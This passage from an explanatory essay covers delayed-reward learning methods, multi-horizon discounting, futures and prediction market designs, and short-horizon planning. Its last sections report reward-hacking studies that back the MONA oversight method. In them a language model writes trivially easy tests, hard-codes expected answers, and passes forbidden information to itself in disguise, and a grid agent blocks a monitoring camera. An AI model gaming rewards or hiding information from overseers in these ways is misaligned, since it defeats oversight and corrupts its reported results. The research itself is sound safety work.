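| One discount factor fixes one horizon | Value functions at several discount factors | Often better scores on Atari games | More to learn, and sometimes inconsistent plans |
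| Resale prices lose touch with the final payoff | Futures markets, traders who hold to the end | Fewer laboratory bubbles | Traders can misprice the futures too |
| Waiting ties up money | Interest on open positions | Mostly theory | Somebody must fund the interest |
| A question may never settle | Self-resolving markets, option-like contracts | Proofs under strong assumptions | Prices may follow opinion or take unlimited time |
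| The agent's model of the future is poor | A shorter planning horizon | Better plans in random test problems | Real neglect of distant rewards |

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

*Return redistribution* changes when the learner receives its reward, so that news of the outcome doesn't have to pass through a long chain of estimates. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a neural network with a memory to predict an episode's total reward at every step. Whenever the prediction changes, the learner receives the change as an immediate reward:

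redistributed reward = new prediction − previous prediction

Suppose reaching the end of a maze earns a reward of 1. Agents reach the end 20% of the time from the start, but 80% of the time once they have picked up a key. An agent receives 0.2 at the start and another 0.6 when it picks up the key. If it then reaches the end, it gets the remaining 0.2, and if it fails, it loses 0.8. Its total is still 1 or 0, but most of the reward for success now comes when it picks up the key.

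Without discounting, redistributing the reward doesn't change the best policy, because every episode keeps its original total. If the predictions are perfect, the redistributed rewards after the next one always average zero, so the learner can choose well by looking only at the next one. If the predictions are imperfect, a correction at the end of the episode keeps the total right, but that part of the reward still arrives as late as it did before.

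Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay. Whether it does can depend on the step size. In the ten-state chain discussed earlier, the learner always moved halfway toward its target. The first state's value was halfway to correct after 19 walks, and a chain twice as long would need only 39. If the learner instead averaged all the targets it had seen, which means step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the zeros from the early walks would stay in the average. Getting halfway would then take roughly 9,000 walks with ten states and about 200 million with twenty. Averaging is a natural choice when outcomes are noisy, so exponential growth is a real danger, but a designer can avoid it.

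RUDDER's three test tasks included features designed to make other methods fail. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect its reward. The right pair gives a reward of -50 immediately and +150 at the end, while any other pair gives +50 immediately. RUDDER learned significantly faster than TD on all three tasks, and its lead grew as the reward delay increased. It also beat Monte Carlo learning on the two tasks where both were tested.

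The results on 52 Atari video games were less impressive. Adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning in 32 games and raised the final score in 29, just over half. The gains were considerable in four games, including Bowling, that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. They acknowledge that the predictor has trouble with very long sequences and can create misleading rewards.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors. The simplest gives every step an equal share of the final reward, much as GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Another predicts the total reward from a random subset of the steps, which makes the prediction easier to learn but less precise.

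The language-model systems of 2025 and 2026 use a similar idea under another name. When γ = 1 and the only reward comes at the end, each TD error before the final step equals the change in the critic's prediction. *VAPO* trained its policy mainly on these changes, as RUDDER does, and succeeded over thousands of steps. Bootstrapping only at likely turning points has improved results, which suggests that predicting at every step may be too frequent.

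### Value functions with several horizons

Faster learning doesn't help if γ is too low, because the learner will quickly learn a value that leaves out the distant future. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) questions the use of a single discount factor.

One can read γ as the chance of surviving each step to collect later rewards. A γ of 0.99 then means a known risk of about 1% per step. If the agent is unsure of the risk, it should discount differently. Suppose that the risk averages 1% per step but might be much lower or higher, following an exponential distribution. The correct weight on a reward t steps away is then

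1/(1 + 0.01t)

This is *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists have often observed in people and animals.

| Steps until the reward | Weight with a known risk of 1% | Weight with an uncertain risk averaging 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

The two weights are almost equal at ten steps, but at 1,000 steps the second is about 2,000 times as large. An agent that survives that long is probably in a safe environment, which the single discount factor doesn't account for. A learner can therefore neglect the distant future because its designer was too confident about a risk, even if the designer estimated the average risk correctly.

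For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is a weighted average of ordinary values at different discount factors. Fedus and colleagues therefore train one network to learn many value functions by Q-learning, then combine them. They also found that learning values for several horizons together often improved a strong Atari-playing agent, whether or not it used hyperbolic discounting to act. The extra predictions seem to help the network learn useful features.

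Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its preference as time passes. If a reward t days away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), a reward of 15 in eleven days is worth 1.25 today and a reward of 10 in ten days is worth 0.91, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. On the tenth day, the 10 is worth its full value and the 15, still a day away, is worth only 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. Exponential discounting avoids such reversals.

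Comparing value functions can also show where an estimate comes from. Two states may look identical at γ = 0.9 and very different at γ = 0.99:

| What follows the state | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A single reward of 1 after ten steps | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| A reward of 0.035 at every step forever | 0.35 | 3.5 |

The comparison can also reveal mistakes before any outcome arrives. If rewards are never negative, raising γ can't lower the correct value of a fixed policy. So if a learner's estimate for that policy is lower at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. Giglio and Kelly's test of financial contracts similarly checks the prices of distant payoffs against those of nearer ones. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because they may all share the same error.

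In *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019), Romoff and colleagues build the comparison into the learner. As *Composite Q-learning* (2019) explains, their method learns the value at the lowest discount factor and then the difference between each value and the next:

W₁ = V(γ₁), W₂ = V(γ₂) − V(γ₁), and so on

Adding the pieces gives the value at the highest discount factor. Each difference follows its own one-step rule:

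W₂(s) = E[(γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W₂(s′)]

where V₁ is the value at γ₁. The learner can settle the short-horizon piece quickly while the others are still changing, and a designer can see how much of an estimate depends on the far future. But the last piece still bootstraps at the highest discount factor, so this method doesn't remove the slow propagation or the build-up of errors over long distances.

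### Futures markets and patient traders

In a market of resellers, the price can stop reflecting the final payoff even if every trader uses the right discount rate. One remedy is a *futures market*, in which people agree today on the price of a share they will exchange on a later date. Traders can then see what others expect the share to cost on that date instead of having to guess.

Economists have tested this on a standard laboratory asset that pays an average dividend of 24 in each of 15 periods, so it is worth 360 at the start and 24 in the last period. Without futures, its price often rises far above fundamental value and then crashes. Noussair and Tucker (2006), in *Futures Markets and Bubble Formation in Experimental Asset Markets*, added a futures contract for every period and found no bubbles in the ordinary market. According to *Experimental studies in monetary theory, industrial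 organization, and financial markets*, the contracts should prevent bubbles because they create common expectations about later prices and help traders reason backward from the end.

A single futures contract does much less. In 1995, David Porter and Vernon Smith tried one that matured halfway through the asset's life, and it had at most a very modest effect. In *A Futures Market Reduces Bubbles but Allows Greater Profit* (2014), Noussair, Tucker and Xu tried one for the last period, where the reasoning should be easiest. They ran 25 sessions at universities in New Zealand and the Netherlands. The table gives price errors as a percentage of average fundamental value.

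| | New Zealand, no futures | New Zealand, futures | Netherlands, no futures | Netherlands, futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, counting direction | +12% | −8% | −3% | −1% |
| Average size of error | 23% | 16% | 10% | 22% |

The futures market significantly reduced overpricing in New Zealand, where bubbles were common. But it didn't significantly change the average size of the pricing errors in either country, so the experiment is better evidence that futures lower prices than that they make prices more accurate. The later journal article, *Futures markets, cognitive ability, and mispricing in experimental asset markets*, reports that futures lowered prices but made them more volatile.

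The participants also overpriced the futures. Those who did well on a short test of careful reasoning tended to sell futures to those who did badly. A futures market can therefore anchor the share price even when its own prices are a poor guide to value.

Resale may not be the only cause of these bubbles. In 2001 Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott found bubbles even when buyers could not resell, which suggests that some people misjudged the asset. A later paper, *Nonspeculative Bubbles Revisited*, is subtitled "Speculation Does Matter". If such misjudgments contribute to bubbles, a remedy also has to help traders work out what the asset is worth.

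Traders who hold to the end tie prices more directly to the final outcome, as long-horizon forecasters did in the chicken markets. A critic trained on the final reward does the same for value estimates in a learning system. The drawback is having to wait for the outcome, which ties up money in a market and makes a learner's targets noisier.

A learner could imitate the complete set of futures contracts by keeping a separate estimate for each later date and training it on what actually happens on that date. This would replace a chain of forecasts with direct ones. The laboratory asset needed only 15 contracts, but a long computer task could need thousands of estimates.

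### Paying traders to wait

Paying interest on open positions compensates traders for tying up their money. In the earlier example, an event had a 95% chance of happening and traders wanted a 20% return over two years, so nobody traded at prices between 0.79 and 0.96.

Suppose the exchange invests the stakes at 4% a year and passes the proceeds to the winner, who then receives 1.08 instead of 1. Buyers will pay up to 0.86, and their opponents will enter at prices above 0.95. The range of prices in which errors can persist shrinks from 0.17 to about 0.10. It would disappear if the stakes earned about 9.5% a year, the return these traders can get elsewhere.

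The required interest therefore differs between traders. A rate high enough for a cautious saver will be too low for a professional who can earn 20% a year from short-term bets. Interest also doesn't help someone with no money left to bet. The argument rests mainly on Page and Clemen's model, so the size of the improvement in real markets is uncertain.

In an internal market, the designer could pay interest to sub-agents that bet on distant outcomes. If the rate is too low, the market will still favour quick bets. If it is too high, a sub-agent could grow rich by holding positions rather than by forecasting accurately.

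### Questions that may never settle

Interest can compensate a trader for a long wait, but some questions never get an answer. For example, we may never learn what would have happened under a different economic policy.

The simplest solution is to run an ordinary prediction market and pay traders according to its final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market is a bubble with no fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which was right about 75% of them. The organisers paid out on the final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid on the replication results, so their accuracy is not evidence that a market works when traders know they will be paid on its final price.

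Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful version. Traders report a probability one after another, and each can see all the earlier reports. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, it will collect ten reports on average. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Every other trader's payment depends on how much closer the trader's report was to the final one than the report before it:

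score = f × ln(q/p) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the previous report, q is the trader's report, and f is the final report. A trader who moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.33 if the final report is 0.9, but −0.22 if it is 0.5.

This is a beauty contest in the sense that traders earn money by predicting a later opinion. But under the right conditions it keeps the private knowledge that the market in Allen and colleagues' model loses. Each report reveals what the trader knew, so the final trader has everyone's evidence. Each trader's best forecast of the final report is then their own honest estimate, as it is for reviewers who pass on all their evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the traders are rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. There must also be enough later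 traders that nobody can gain by misleading the last one.

Those conditions are hard to meet. If all the traders rely on the same faulty newspaper article, their evidence is not independent, and no outcome will expose the mistake. Traders have a reason to contribute, because nobody earns anything if everyone repeats the starting estimate. But if all the later traders copy the first, a first trader who moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.99 will score 0.64 whatever the truth is. The design therefore makes an honest consensus possible, but it does not rule out a beauty contest, in which traders predict one another's estimates rather than the truth.

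*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) describes how to keep a bet linked to facts by turning it into a game. For example, no single trial could prove the claim that some treatment will succeed in every trial anyone ever runs, and a failure would rule out only one treatment. In the proposed market, the claim works like an option to exchange this question for one that can be settled. Someone who holds the claim can choose a treatment, an opponent then chooses a trial, and the result decides who gets paid.

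Settling the original claim at a deadline would be simpler, but it can give the wrong answer at every deadline. For example, it is false that some number is at least as large as every other number, but this looks true if one checks only the numbers up to 100, because 100 is the largest of them. Checking up to a million gives the same wrong answer, because a million is then the largest.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, as with a logical inductor, no trader can exploit their theoretical market and every price converges. A claim's price approaches 1 if some program can always win the game for it. But a claim can be true even if no such program exists, and the proof doesn't establish where its price will settle in that case.

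Every completed game in this market ends with a checkable fact, so the market is less open than a self-resolving one to becoming a beauty contest, in which traders bet on each other's opinions. However, players can delay their moves indefinitely, so prices may follow opinion for a long time before anyone tests the claim. One side's winning moves may also be harder to find, and the price would then reflect that difficulty as well as the claim's probability.

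### When a shorter horizon gives better plans

The remedies above try to give distant outcomes their proper weight. But an agent with little information about the distant future can sometimes do better by ignoring part of it.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 can either take a reward of 1 now or try to reach a state that gives a reward of 0.1 at every later step. Reaching that state is worth 9.9, but an attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, so trying is worth about 0.5 and the agent should take the 1. If the agent estimates the success rate from five attempts, there is a 23% chance that at least one succeeds. Its estimate will then be at least 20%, so it will value trying at about 2 or more and wrongly choose that over the immediate reward.

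If the agent plans with γ = 0.9, the place is worth only 0.9, so the agent always takes the 1, whatever happened in the five attempts. The lower discount factor prevents the mistake by giving later rewards less weight. But if the true chance were 50%, trying would be worth about 5, and the agent would still take the 1, even with a million observations.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as a form of *regularisation*, restricting a learner so that it can't fit the noise in its data. At γ = 0, the agent takes the largest immediate reward, so only one policy can be best, barring ties. As γ approaches 1, more policies could be best, depending on how the world works. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies are candidates, and an agent with little data can easily choose the wrong one.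 *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the number of candidates appears to grow gradually with γ, which makes γ a useful setting to adjust.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss from planning with a lower γ is at most

R(γₑ − γ)/[(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/d)/(2n)]

γₑ is the discount factor in the objective, R is the largest reward, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and d is the chance that the limit fails. The first term is the cost of neglecting later rewards. The second is the cost of errors in the model, and it shrinks as n grows.

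With γₑ = 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor 2/(1 − γ)² from 20,000 to 200, but raises the first term from 0 to 90R, close to the worst possible loss of 100R. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of the trade-off than its size.

Jiang and colleagues created 1,000 random ten-state problems whose objective used a discount factor of 0.99, and gave the agent 5 to 50 short recordings. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed well below 0.99. In a larger problem, where the agent planned by simulating possible futures, the best planning depth also increased with the number of simulations. A designer can choose the planning discount factor by testing plans on data that the agent hasn't used. This method did almost as well as the best fixed value for each amount of data.

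The learning method can also limit the useful horizon. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) found that a standard algorithm began to fail on one task when γ exceeded 0.99, although longer horizons matched the objective better. It kept γ low and learned a substitute reward under which short-sighted choices increased the long-run total. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) proposes that the agent plan further ahead in states where its model is more accurate.

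Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, conclude that a short horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't see the full state of its environment. But such an agent often needs to gather information that only helps it later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that values information with one that considers only rewards. At γ = 0.99, the planner that values information succeeded 7 percentage points more often on a diagnosis task and 22 points more often on a task of choosing between uncertain options. At γ = 0.9 the advantage vanished, because neither planner looked far enough ahead for the extra observations to be useful.

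### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

An agent that predicts the future very well may still need a short horizon if its reward is a poor measure of what people want. Such an agent can earn a high reward in a way that its designer would reject, which is called *reward hacking*. Giving more weight to final outcomes makes this problem worse, because the agent gets better at planning toward the wrong outcomes.

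Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by r + γV(s′), where V comes from the rewards that later followed. MONA replaces this with

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer approves of an action if it seems likely to be useful later. The agent can therefore learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer understands why that step is useful. The agent gains nothing from setting up a later reward in a way that the overseer doesn't understand.

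In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward if the tests were correct and another if the code passed them. Under ordinary training, the second reward also reinforced how the model wrote its tests, so it learned to write correct but trivially easy ones. MONA used the same rewards, but applied the second only to the code-writing step. The model received less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. In a second task, a language model learned to pass forbidden information to its next step in disguise under ordinary training but not under MONA.

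The third experiment used a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block it, while the one-step MONA agent learned the intended behaviour. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very noisy approval, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

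MONA depends on keeping approval separate from the actual outcome, so it also needs to avoid valuations that anticipate later rewards perfectly. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the hacking came back. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice a hidden trick, correctly forecast a high reward and lead the overseer to approve of the trick without understanding it.

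The method also doesn't prevent some hacks. In the programming task, the model could still cheat within a single step by writing code that recognised the tests and printed the expected answers. The overseer must be able to judge each step, so designers may need to make the steps small.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which experts at first took for a mistake and which MONA would probably have discouraged. For this reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could usually detect and correct. It makes more sense when undetected hacking would be very harmful and nobody can reliably check the outcome.

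A good overseer may also be hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalysed the original data from the camera task, then tried replacing the ideal overseer with one that had learned from examples.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

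The agent with the learned overseer didn't hack, but it rarely did the task either. Heath attributes this to too little training, since these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The result therefore doesn't show how much a learned overseer would reduce performance after full training, or whether the hacking would return.
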